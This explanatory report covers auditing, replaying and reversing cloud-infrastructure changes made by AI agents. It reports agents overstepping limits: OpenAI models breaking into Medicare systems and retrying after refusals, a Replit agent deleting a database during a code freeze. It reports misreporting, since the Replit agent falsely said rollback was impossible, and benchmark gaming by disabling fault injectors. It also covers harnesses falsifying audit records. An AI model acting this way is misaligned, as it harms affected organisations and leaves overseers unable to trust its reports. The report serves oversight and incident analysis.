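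Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost network, or $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. These amounts are negligible for an agent that changes a cluster a few times a night. However, the measurements come mostly from synthetic events and one laptop-class machine. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and recommend a public blockchain for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party to hold the evidence.

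None of these methods can detect an event that never reached the log. The audit events that OpenAI lost would have left a hash chain intact, because the faulty service never published them. A hash chain also can't detect an entry that was false when the harness wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and then modified aider to falsify that record. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, including 14 in which aider left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

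### A second writer

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that someone who wasn't present during an agent's run can verify without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen have nothing of the kind, and three have only an append-only log that the framework itself writes.

Records of an agent's actions can be incomplete even when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, 19 of 28 SWE-agent records looked complete but lacked tool calls that the model had made, either because it had sent several at once or because the harness had rejected an argument.

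In the main experiment, five harnesses carried out 14 short coding tasks. The researchers then removed, changed or invented one item in each of 115 records. Three language models and a group of people read the altered and unaltered records without knowing which was which.

| Reader | Identified the fault in the task | Called an altered record altered | Called an unaltered record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
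| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The models that read the records were much better at diagnosing the fault than at noticing that somebody had changed the record. Gemini caught the most alterations, but only by also flagging two in five unaltered records as suspect. The models also overestimated how well they could support their answers. They overstated the share of their citations that rested on something other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points.

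Checking the harness's record against independent logs worked far better than having a more careful reader examine it. The researchers placed one logging program between the harness and the model, and another where the harness started processes and changed files. The harness couldn't write to either log. Software then compared the logs with the harness's record. Entries found only in the logs were omissions, and entries found only in the harness's record were inventions or rewrites.

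When the researchers fixed the rules before the runs, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, it caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exemptions the researchers had named in advance. They reduced the 37 false alarms to one by adding exemptions after reading the records, so the later test is better evidence.

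The independent logs need to cover both the model and the environment. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before showing the result to the model, so the log of what the model read also contained the false result. The environment log contained the test's real exit code (the number a program returns to signal success or failure), which revealed the change in all 11 runs where the test failed.

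When an agent changes a cluster, the control plane logs the requests it receives, which gives investigators a partial record independent of the agent's own trace. Dana's colleague used this audit log to resolve the conflict over the image. The log doesn't show what the agent read or wrote before it sent a request, so a company that wants to check the whole trace also needs an independent log of the traffic between the harness and the model. The model's provider may be able to supply one. In a study of 84 runs on coding tasks that took at most seven minutes, the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls matched the researchers' log exactly. Nobody has yet published a similar test on infrastructure changes.

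### Replaying a run and rerunning the model

Investigators may want to see whether the agent would make the same choice again. They can test this with a rerun, in which a live model receives the same inputs and generates new answers. A replay cannot test it, because software supplies the model's original answers from storage and no model makes a new decision.

A rerun may lead to a different decision for several reasons. Language models normally choose each word at random from a set of likely ones. Yun and colleagues note that a provider-hosted model may give different answers even with this randomness set to zero. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, adds that providers can change a model's weights (its learned parameters) without notice, and that prompts, tools and documents change separately. The traffic reading from 02:12 is also lost unless the trace contains it, and a new query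 would return the morning's traffic.

Suppose the colleague reruns the model 100 times on the saved inputs, and it chooses eight copies 70 times and ten copies 30 times. This shows that eight was a likely choice for that model with that information, so the company should expect it again. It doesn't show why the agent chose eight that night. If the model never chose eight in the reruns, the trace could still be accurate, because the provider might have updated the model since. Rerunning the model with live tools could also repeat the change, so the colleague should use a test cluster.

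Replaying a saved run avoids the randomness but is difficult to implement. NovaFabric is an experimental system that saves an agent's run in a signed file and can replay it. In ten test scenarios, it supplied every model answer from storage instead of contacting a live model. But only two of ten runs that used tools finished, because the system didn't also substitute the tools' stored answers. It captured every expected model call and MCP tool call, but its average completeness was about 65 percent when the measure included the other kinds of event each scenario should have produced.

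A successful replay shows how the harness handled the stored answers, for example whether it turned the agent's instruction into the right command. It can't show that those answers are genuine. NovaFabric signs its files, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that anyone with the signing key can sign a false file, and no later check will detect the forgery.

### OpenAI's log review

The running example has one agent, one change and a known time. An investigation is much slower when a company doesn't know which run to look for, as OpenAI found in 2026. *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes models that accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI had to search its agents' records after the fact, and the case is well documented, though it didn't involve a cloud-operations change.

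A model assigned to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions found a way into the non-public part of a Medicare statistics service, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

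The access took place on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it about eight weeks later, in mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation runs. It had begun that review because its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, using a publicly available address. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the review now goes back to November 2025. *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on it in early October.

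The two delays had different causes. For the first eight weeks, nobody had found the existing evidence. For the next four, OpenAI knew about the access but the Australian government did not. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Once informed, the affected organisation can preserve its own evidence, including server logs it might otherwise delete. It also needs the trace from the agent's operator, because its own logs can't show what task the agent was trying to complete.

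Live monitoring can be much faster. In another case that OpenAI disclosed in September, its monitoring flagged an agent using the internet's address system to contact an outside chatbot from a restricted environment. The alert came within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later, according to The Indian Express. Chetan Arora of Monash University told the newspaper that the Medicare case also had a recognisable pattern, in which the agent was refused and then tried another route. Searching for that pattern might also have narrowed down the old logs, if the harness had recorded refusals in a consistent form.

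The format of the records affects how much work an investigation takes. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection (hidden instructions in a document that an agent reads) in a synthetic log and looked for the safety check that had evaluated the resulting action. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. When the log had a separate field for safety checks, a query returned only the correct entry. The researchers wrote both the scenario and the queries, so a real investigation would probably benefit less from such a field.

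### What to keep

The Medicare case is a strong argument for keeping full traces for a long time. If OpenAI had deleted them after 30 days, the record of 18 June would have been gone about a month before anyone knew to look for it. Infrastructure faults can stay hidden even longer, particularly when an access grant does no damage until somebody uses it.

Full traces are also dangerous to keep because they can contain customers' messages, internal documents and every credential the agent has read. According to Crane, the PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file. A full trace of that session could therefore have contained a working token for the company's account, which anyone who broke into the archive could have used.

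Software can remove secrets from a trace before saving it. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests, after a repair to its rules, NovaFabric removed all 14 types of planted credential and kept all nine harmless look-alikes. Removing a credential completely can destroy useful evidence, because investigators may need to know whether the agent used the same token twice. Replacing each secret with its own consistent label would preserve that information.

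Encryption protects the details that investigators do need. Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each event with a separate key, so a company can let an auditor read only three events out of a thousand. The company loses this control if a court orders it to hand over the key for a whole batch, because the recipient can then read every event in the batch. Destroying the batch key makes the contents unreadable but leaves the hashes in place.

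The hardest decision is whether to record the agent's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it may reveal private or proprietary information, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Under their approach, Dana's colleague would have the traffic reading and the request for eight copies but not the sentence that connects them. That sentence is weaker evidence than the tool results, but it can still help an investigator find the mistake, for example if the agent wrote that 31 percent was the spare capacity when it was the capacity in use.

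Storing the most useful records is cheap. At 512 bytes per event, a million events take up about half a gigabyte, although the full contents of each call need more. A company could reasonably keep its audit logs, tool calls and linking identifiers for years, and encrypted traces that include the agent's reasoning for several months, subject to the legal retention periods that apply to it. It should suspend deletion as soon as anyone opens an incident. The full traces of access grants and data deletions are worth keeping longer, because the people who need them may not realize it until the following year.

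## Which changes can be undone, and what proves it?

Dana's colleague now knows that the 02:14 request cut the chat service from twelve copies to eight and moved it from image 41 to 42. Restoring both settings is the obvious repair, but it won't undo the nearly seven hours of worse answers that customers have already had, and other engineers may have changed the service since. Because some changes are permanent, a company should know whether a change can be fully reversed before an agent makes it.

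### Four kinds of change

Database engineers faced this problem long before agents existed. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem described the saga, a long operation whose steps each come with a second step that offsets the first if the operation later fails. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply the idea to agents. They call an action *a* reversible if there is another action, *a*⁻¹, such that

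a⁻¹ ∘ a = id

An action *a* is reversible if it has an exact inverse *a*⁻¹, so that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves everything as it was. It is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action can produce an acceptable result. It is irreversible if no such action exists or taking it would be impractical.

It helps to separate reversible cloud changes that one command can undo from those that require a saved copy.

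| Kind of change | Cloud example | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Cutting a service from twelve copies to eight | Set twelve again | Requests that failed in the meantime |
| Restorable from a copy | Deleting a database that has a separate backup | Restore the backup | A gap for anything written after the backup |
| Compensable only | Starting 100 expensive machines by mistake | Delete them and ask the provider for a credit | Any cost the provider won't refund |
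| Irreversible | Making a folder of customer records public | Nobody can. The company can only close the folder and warn people | Copies that strangers have made |

The same command can belong in different rows. Deleting a database is irreversible if no backup exists, and with a delay like Railway's 48 hours, a deletion can be undone only until the delay ends. Even the cut to eight copies can be exactly undone only while somebody knows there were twelve.

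*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. The earlier state must be fully recorded, whoever made the change must already be able to restore that state without another person's help, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log that contains the old values meets only the first requirement. On a strict reading, exact restoration after the 02:14 image change became impossible when the first customer read an answer from version 42.

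Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools that agents can call through MCP. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable. These labels are drafts written with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample that included all 31 restorable tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, and rated only two tools as restorable. The ratings differed from the draft labels partly because of assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it. A company that labels its own tools should therefore write down the assumptions behind each label.

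Zhai and colleagues score a whole task by its reversibility ratio ρ, the share of the agent's tools that are either harmless or exactly reversible. They derive that a run of *n* actions will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* that are neither. For an agent with ten tools, one of which deletes databases, ρ is 0.9, so a run of 100 actions should include an average of ten deletions. That follows only if the agent uses all its tools equally often. A real agent might never delete a database, or might do it in its first step, so the ratio is a poor guide to the risk of any particular change.

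### What rollback records leave out

Rolling back a Kubernetes Deployment restores an earlier version of its template, which describes the image and settings for each copy of the application. The template often refers to other objects by name, such as a configuration object or a secret. If an agent has edited one of those objects, a rollback restores the reference but leaves the new contents in place. It doesn't restore customer data either. Kubernetes keeps only ten old revisions by default, and if an administrator sets that limit to zero, the Deployment can't be rolled back.

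A later change can also cancel the rollback. Dana's colleague can return the Deployment to image 41 with one command, but chat.yaml still specifies image 42, so image 42 will come back the next time the agent applies that file. According to a warning in the Kubernetes documentation, applying a file also overwrites a number of copies that somebody has set by hand.

Terraform's state links each entry in the configuration to a real object in the cloud, such as a particular database. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, explains in *State* that the tool stores this data in a local file by default and keeps one backup of the previous version. If the file is missing, Terraform has no record of what it built and plans to build everything again.

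Restoring an old state file changes the record of cloud resources but not the resources themselves, according to *Roll back workspace state*, a guide for users of Harness' deployment platform. Suppose Terraform creates a database on Tuesday and an engineer restores Monday's state on Wednesday. The database is still running and costing money, but Terraform has no record of it and may create a second one. HashiCorp's *Manage workspace state* warns of both outcomes, which it calls orphaned and duplicated resources.

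Terraform has no undo command. HashiCorp's *Terraform Rollback and Infrastructure Recovery Best Practices* recommends going back to the last stable configuration in version control, reviewing the plan Terraform generates, and applying it. If the bad change deleted a database, applying the old configuration creates a new, empty one. If a change fails halfway, Terraform doesn't automatically roll back the part it has finished, according to HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration*. The running system may then match neither the old configuration nor the new one.

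Version control shows who edited the configuration, when, and often why, but it doesn't record changes made directly to the infrastructure. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) notes that tools like Terraform can detect an outside change to a machine they already manage but can't discover a new subnet created outside them. If an agent created that subnet with a cloud command, restoring last week's configuration would leave the subnet in place.

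After a database is deleted, only a backup still contains its data, and the backup may be deleted too. When a customer deletes a database on Amazon's managed database service, AWS also deletes the automated backups in the same region unless the customer chooses to keep them, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. Manual snapshots survive. Retained automated backups still expire on their usual schedule, so AWS's *Retaining automated backups* strongly suggests taking a final snapshot too.

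### The DataTalks.Club deletion

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a platform that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. The platform ran on AWS and held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, its founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes how a missing state file and vanishing backups nearly made him lose the records of every course he had run there.

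He was moving a different website to AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent advised him to keep the new project separate from the course platform. He put both in the same Terraform setup anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

At about 10 pm on Thursday 26 February, he had the agent start deploying the website. He had recently changed computers, and the Terraform state was still on the old one, so Terraform planned to create everything from scratch. He later recalled in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that the plan contained about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. The agent was already applying the plan because he had turned off its permission checks. He stopped the agent, but it had already created some duplicates of his production systems.

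Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. While it worked, he fetched an archive containing the production state file from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, and Grigorev didn't notice that the production state file had replaced the one that listed the duplicates.

The agent then had trouble deleting the remaining duplicates one at a time. It proposed running "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in the state, arguing that Terraform had created these resources and could remove them more cleanly. This would have been reasonable before the agent unpacked the archive. Grigorev let it go ahead, and at about 11 pm the command deleted the course platform's database, network, cluster and load balancers. Terraform can list what it will delete and wait for confirmation, which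 would have given him a chance to see the production database, but the command ran with automatic approval.

He was calm at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 am. But the console showed no snapshots. The event log recorded the latest backup, but nothing opened when he clicked on the entry. The log was good evidence that a backup had once existed, but not that it still did.

Around midnight Grigorev upgraded his support plan, which added about 10 percent to his AWS bill, and support replied in about 40 minutes. The deletion request had covered everything, but AWS still had a snapshot that he couldn't see. AWS restored it to his account about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. According to AWS's documentation, its support team may be able to recover a deleted database for up to six days, but this isn't guaranteed. If the snapshot was the one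 from 2 am, it lacked the last 21 hours of students' work. Grigorev doesn't say whether anything was missing.

"This incident was my fault," he wrote. He blamed himself for letting the agent run Terraform commands and for relying on backups without testing a full restore. He told Fortune the same thing (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). It is hard to disagree, since he had overruled a good warning and switched off the permission checks. Still, the agent replaced the state file and then proposed the command that made the replacement disastrous.

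### A restore test every night

Grigorev now reviews each Terraform plan and runs destructive commands himself. He turned on deletion protection, moved the state to shared storage, and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. He also built a test that runs every night:

1. At 2 am, AWS makes its usual automated backup.
2. At about 3 am, a small program creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.
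3. A second program counts the rows in one table to check that the database is usable.
4. The program then stops the new database, so that he pays only for storage, and deletes the previous night's copy.

A nightly test restore is much better evidence than a log entry for a backup, because it shows each day that somebody could restore the data and roughly how long it would take. It also leaves a recent copy ready to use. The row count is a weak check, though. It would probably succeed even if half the rows were missing or a faulty program had overwritten every grade with zero. Comparing the count with the previous night's, and a few known records with their expected values, would catch more of these problems.

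### An agent that wrongly ruled out a rollback

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an AI agent from Replit, which hosts applications and the tools for writing them. During a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and wrote in a post that "the rollback did work" (quoted in The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025).

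SFist (2025) reported that Replit attributed the agent's claim that a rollback would not restore the database to hallucination. The claim also contradicted a passage in the product's documentation, quoted by The Stack, which states that a rollback includes database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding data that he could have restored in full. The opposite error, in which an agent promises a rollback that doesn't exist, would be worse because people might rely on it when approving a deletion. An agent's statement about reversibility should therefore be checked against the documentation and, preferably, with a test restore.

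Restoring a Replit checkpoint could also deprive investigators of part of the record of what the agent did. According to Replit, checkpoints cover the code, the files, connected databases and the context of the conversation with the AI, so somebody should copy the conversation before a rollback.

### A fault that blocked its own repair

Even when a change has an exact inverse, people may be unable to carry it out. On 11 December 2024, engineers at OpenAI, not an AI agent, released a new monitoring service to the company's Kubernetes clusters. Removing the service would have solved the problem it caused, but for more than an hour the engineers couldn't reach the controls needed to remove it, according to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*.

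The service made every machine in a cluster send expensive requests to the control plane. In clusters with thousands of machines, these requests overwhelmed the control plane. Software that is already running can mostly continue without a control plane, but OpenAI's services depended on it to find each other's addresses. Saved addresses kept them working for up to 20 minutes, which hid the fault while the release spread. OpenAI had tested the service on a staging cluster, but it caused no problems there because the fault appeared only above a certain cluster size.

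Alerts went off at 3:13 pm Pacific time, and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16. But to remove the service, they had to send a request to the control plane, which the service had overloaded. They simultaneously tried shrinking the clusters, blocking network access to the administrative API, and giving the API servers more capacity. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38, more than four hours after the diagnosis.

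An agent that repairs clusters through the same control plane would have been locked out too, however good its rollback plan was. OpenAI said it would build emergency access that works even when the control plane is overloaded. A company that lets agents change a control plane, or the network used to reach it, needs similar access and should test it while normal access is unavailable.

### Going back from version 47 to 41

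Returning the chat service to image 41 is fairly simple at 09:05 the next morning because image 42 is still the newest. It would be harder if customers took five days to complain and the team released a new version on each of those days.

| Version | What it introduced | Effect of returning to 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | A fault in how the service shortens long conversations | The fault goes away |
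| 43 | A security patch | The security hole reopens |
| 44 | A fix for charging some customers twice | The double charges return |
| 45 | A button for downloading conversations | The button disappears |
| 46 | A fix for crashes on large files | The crashes return |
| 47 | A new format for saved conversations | Version 41 can't read conversations saved since the release |

The rollback removes one fault but also removes three good fixes and a feature, and customers can't open their latest conversations. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem (a pull request is a proposed code change) and expect it to get worse as AI speeds up development. If the team released four versions a day instead of one, 20 versions would follow version 42 in the same five days, and Kubernetes, which keeps ten old versions by default, would no longer have version 41.

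Commands that undo "the last change" are particularly risky here. The plain Kubernetes undo command would roll back from version 47 to 46, which still has the fault. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with Git, a version-control program, an agent saved a change and then a colleague saved another. The agent's usual undo command removed the colleague's change from the branch and left the agent's in place.

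A less obvious version of the problem appeared in databases. An agent created a table, and somebody later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state, but it also deleted the row. A check that compared only the first and last states would have counted this as a perfect rollback. With text files, restoring the saved original erased the later edit in all eight cases. Merging the versions instead kept the later edit and removed the agent's in the four cases where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. Where they were on the same line, the program left the file unchanged for somebody to resolve the conflict. The tests used small local files and databases, so they show how these errors happen but not how often.

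### Rollback, feature switches and fix-forward

Instead of rolling back, the team can turn off the faulty code with a feature switch, a setting that disables one part of a program while the rest keeps running. Or it can fix forward by releasing a version 48 that repairs the fault and keeps everything else.

| | Return to 41 | Feature switch | Fix-forward to 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the three later fixes? | No | Yes | Yes |
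| What the team needs | Image 41, and data that it can read | A switch that someone built in advance | A correct diagnosis and time to test a patch |
| Main risk | Old faults return | Other code may depend on the disabled part | The patch may be wrong |

Papapanagiotou and colleagues want Google to rely on feature switches and AI that writes and releases targeted patches, because reverting to an earlier version can undo security work. They don't report how often such patches succeed. DORA's surveys give some reason for caution, since people who had adopted AI more also reported more deployments that needed immediate repair.

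Rollback still has an advantage when few changes have been made since, because the old version has worked before and nobody needs to understand the fault before restoring it. Even then, rollback can make a failure worse, as it did in 2012 when staff at the trading firm Knight Capital tried it during a costly failure. For the chat service, going back to version 41 is the best first step on the morning after the change. Five days later, the team should turn off the faulty code if a switch exists and then release version 48. The simplest version 48 removes only the change introduced in version 42. That is fairly safe if the later versions left that code alone, but it needs careful testing if they built on it.

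Flipping a feature switch changes a live system. If an agent can flip one, the company needs the same permission and log entry as for any other change. The log entry should also name who will decide when to turn the feature back on.

### What a rollback record must prove

Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. A rollback record should contain evidence of four things. The entries below are invented examples for the 02:14 change.

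| What to prove | Useful entry | Entry that proves little |
|---|---|---|
| Someone saved the earlier state | Twelve copies, the exact hash of image 41, and the versions of its configuration and secrets, saved at 02:13 | "Previous version available" |
| The restore works | The same steps succeeded on a test cluster four days earlier and took six minutes | "Rollback plan attached" |
| The result is right | At 09:20, twelve copies were running image 41, sample questions got normal answers, and no later change was missing | "Command succeeded" |
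| The side effects are known | 212 failed requests, about seven hours of worse answers, and image 42 still in chat.yaml | "None reported" |

The saved state should identify the image by its hash because somebody could put different software under the name "version 41". For secrets, saving a version number is safer than saving a copy of the password. The state has to be saved before the change is made. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a change counts as restorable only after the system has confirmed that the saved state exists. When they made the save fail, the scheme treated the change as irreversible and withheld it.

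A restore test goes out of date as the system changes, so the record should include the test's date and conditions. A test on a small, healthy cluster wouldn't have revealed OpenAI's problem. The record should also name the account that will carry out the restore. Only AWS's staff could recover Grigorev's data, and a plan that depends on a support team should include how long that team might take.

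To check the result of undoing a change, the company needs to test separately whether the bad effect is gone and whether other people's later work is still there. For the second test, it can compare the service's current generation number with the one the agent's change produced. If the numbers differ, somebody else has changed the service, and a person should review those changes before anyone restores the old state.

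Existing systems are worst at handling side effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep running and retain memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism. It recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. For the chat service, that would mean linking the 212 failed requests to the capacity cut, and the cut to the traffic reading of 31 percent. If an engineer later discovered that the traffic monitor had been wrong all week, they could follow the links to find every other service the agent had shrunk because of the monitor's readings, and the customers who may be owed a credit.

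## Can agents safely reverse their own changes?

An engineer can undo an agent's change if they have a record of the earlier state and a tested way to restore it. Several research systems automate this so that an agent can try a repair, check the result and undo the repair if it failed. If automatic reversal were reliable, people would have less reason to approve each change beforehand. So far it has worked in test clusters, on faults that show up in monitoring, and only while nobody else is changing the same resources.

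### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs Kubernetes applications without human involvement. It divides the work between four agents. A detection agent notices the failure and a diagnosis agent looks for the cause, but neither can change anything. A mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair. If the repair fails, an undo agent reverses it by working mechanically through a list of saved states. The undo agent is therefore closer to ordinary automation, like Google's Actus.

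STRATUS follows a rule called Transactional No-Regression: a failed repair must leave the system no worse than it was before. To compare two states, STRATUS gives each one a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

Here A is the number of active alerts in state s, V is the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about speed or availability), and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. A total outage has infinite severity.

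1. The mitigation agent saves the current state, s₀.
2. It runs a repair of at most 20 commands, which leaves the system in state s₁.
3. If the system is still up and μ(s₁) ≤ μ(s₀), the agent keeps the repair.
4. Otherwise the undo agent restores s₀.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent shuts down a service to replace its image, and severity rises from 15 to 24. The new image is faulty, so severity reaches 30 when the service restarts. Because 30 is higher than the original 15, the undo agent restores the old state. In another example, the agent moves work off a machine, and severity rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9. The agent keeps this repair because the rule allows severity to rise temporarily.

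Chen and colleagues prove that a completed repair never leaves severity above its initial value, b. The agent keeps a repair only if it didn't raise severity, and undoing a repair returns severity to its previous value. The proof assumes that only one agent writes at a time, that undo restores the saved state exactly, that each repair has a limited number of commands, and that the system doesn't change while the agents are only reading. In a real cluster, traffic could rise or a disk could fail while the agents are reading, and severity could exceed b without any agent having changed anything.

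STRATUS saves the earlier state of each resource alongside the command that changes it, so that the change can be undone. It reverses the latest command first, so a Deployment that an agent has edited twice ends up at its original version rather than the version between the two edits. STRATUS blocks some commands that it couldn't reverse, such as deleting a namespace, and replaces others. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

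### What happened when the researchers removed undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which inject faults into small applications on live test clusters. They then repeated the tests with parts of STRATUS switched off.

| Agent | Repaired in AIOpsLab (13 problems) | Repaired in ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
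| STRATUS, retrying without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine problems with undo and three without it, where later attempts rarely rescued a system that a failed attempt had made worse. On ITBench, removing undo made no difference to the success rate, so the measured benefit of undo comes from six problems in one benchmark. In eight of the 18 ITBench problems, restarting the failing program was enough, because the software that injected the fault didn't recognise the restarted copy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting might not work on real faults, such as a wrong setting, that persist afterwards.

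The AIOpsLab results also show how much STRATUS relies on trial and error. Its first plan worked in only two of the 13 problems, and it retried at least five times in more than 30 percent of them. It took an average of 812 seconds per problem, compared with 223 for the benchmark's own agent. Failed attempts are harmless in a test cluster, but in production STRATUS would be making them on a service that customers are using.

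### Newer models on a harder benchmark

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems, including disk errors and overloads that continue after their original cause is gone. It can also add noise, meaning brief, harmless disturbances unrelated to the fault. The table shows how often three agents repaired the system.

| Agent and model | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
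| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% |

Clark and colleagues, several of whom also built STRATUS, attribute its top score in tests without noise to undoing changes and retrying. But they don't report results for STRATUS with undo removed, and Claude Code, which didn't have STRATUS's undo mechanism, scored within three points of it. In tests with noise, Claude Code scored 15 points higher than STRATUS. A stronger model may need undo less often.

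These scores don't fully capture what an agent leaves behind. The benchmark checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy, so it could miss an unnecessary edit elsewhere. Such edits are a realistic risk because the agents tended to treat the first anomaly they found as the cause. In one problem, the real fault was a missing setting in the application's frontend, but STRATUS focused on another service's low memory limit.

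An agent can also repair a system after misdiagnosing the fault. In the runs without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet repaired the system in 61.5 percent of the cases it misdiagnosed. A change record that copied the agent's diagnosis into the "reason" field would be wrong for these repairs, and their success would make the error harder to notice.

Clark and colleagues also found that agents could cheat on the older benchmarks by finding the fault injector and switching it off. SREGym hides the injector, but the researchers still warn that a high score isn't enough evidence to give an agent production access.

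### ARBITER

STRATUS lets an agent make changes fairly freely and relies on undoing them afterwards. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) limits the agent to four actions: add one copy of a service, raise its processor allowance slightly, move one copy off a machine, or return a service to an earlier image. The planner, which can be a language model or a set of fixed rules, proposes one action in a structured form but has no permission to change the cluster itself.

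Ordinary software checks the proposal against the list of actions and their size limits. It then checks current conditions, such as whether the service can spare a copy and whether other repairs are under way. If the proposal passes, the software saves the prior state where the action needs it, then makes the change. For some actions, it also monitors the result before keeping the change or restoring the prior state.

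Habibi and Leon-Garcia tested ARBITER on four machines running a social-network application with about 25 services. In ten runs, they released a faulty image after one minute. ARBITER returned to the earlier image every time, about 80 seconds after the fault began. Kubernetes' usual autoscaler, which adds copies when processor use rises, added copies of the faulty image in five runs. In the other five, the faulty image was slow without using more processor time, so the autoscaler did nothing.

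Fixed rules chose the action in all ten runs. Three Claude models later received the saved evidence from those runs, and all made the same choice as the rules. In a separate live test, Claude Sonnet picked the right service to repair in all five runs, although the fault had appeared in a different service. Despite these correct choices, the slowest one percent of requests took longer than under the autoscaler, with a median of 4.39 seconds against 3.12.

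The ten rollbacks reversed a release by the researchers, not a change that ARBITER had made. After ARBITER adds a copy or raises a processor allowance, a monitor can automatically reverse that action if the copies stop being ready for traffic. No such monitor covers moving a copy or returning to an earlier image, so if ARBITER chose the wrong image, a person would have to notice and correct it. The published results don't describe a run in which the monitor restored a saved state, so they are better evidence that ARBITER can choose and block actions than that it can undo them.

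Every plan in these tests needed approval, but a test program approved any plan that passed the checks. The tests therefore don't show whether people would have caught a bad plan. The checks rejected all 11 deliberately bad inputs and one of 78 model proposals, a proposal to add three copies when the limit was one.

### Microreboot's seven actions

*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) also doesn't let agents run commands directly. Agents can build a plan from seven actions, which a small trusted program then checks and carries out. Each action has a defined way to recover if the plan fails.

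| Action | How the system recovers |
|---|---|
| Restart a service | Restart it again |
| Drain traffic from a service | Send the traffic back |
| Restore traffic | Drain it again |
| Cut off a failing dependency | Reset the connection to its default |
| Limit the rate of requests | Remove the limit |
| Change the number of copies | Change it back |
| Roll back a configuration | Restore the configuration it replaced |

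The list leaves out irreversible actions, such as destructive database changes, which a person has to authorise separately. Restarting a service fits the list awkwardly because it's safe to repeat but can't be undone for the requests it interrupted. In data from Alibaba's systems, restarting one service affected a median of eight services and a maximum of 177. Bindschaedler's system uses records of recent requests to work out which services should restart together, and drains traffic from heavily connected ones first.

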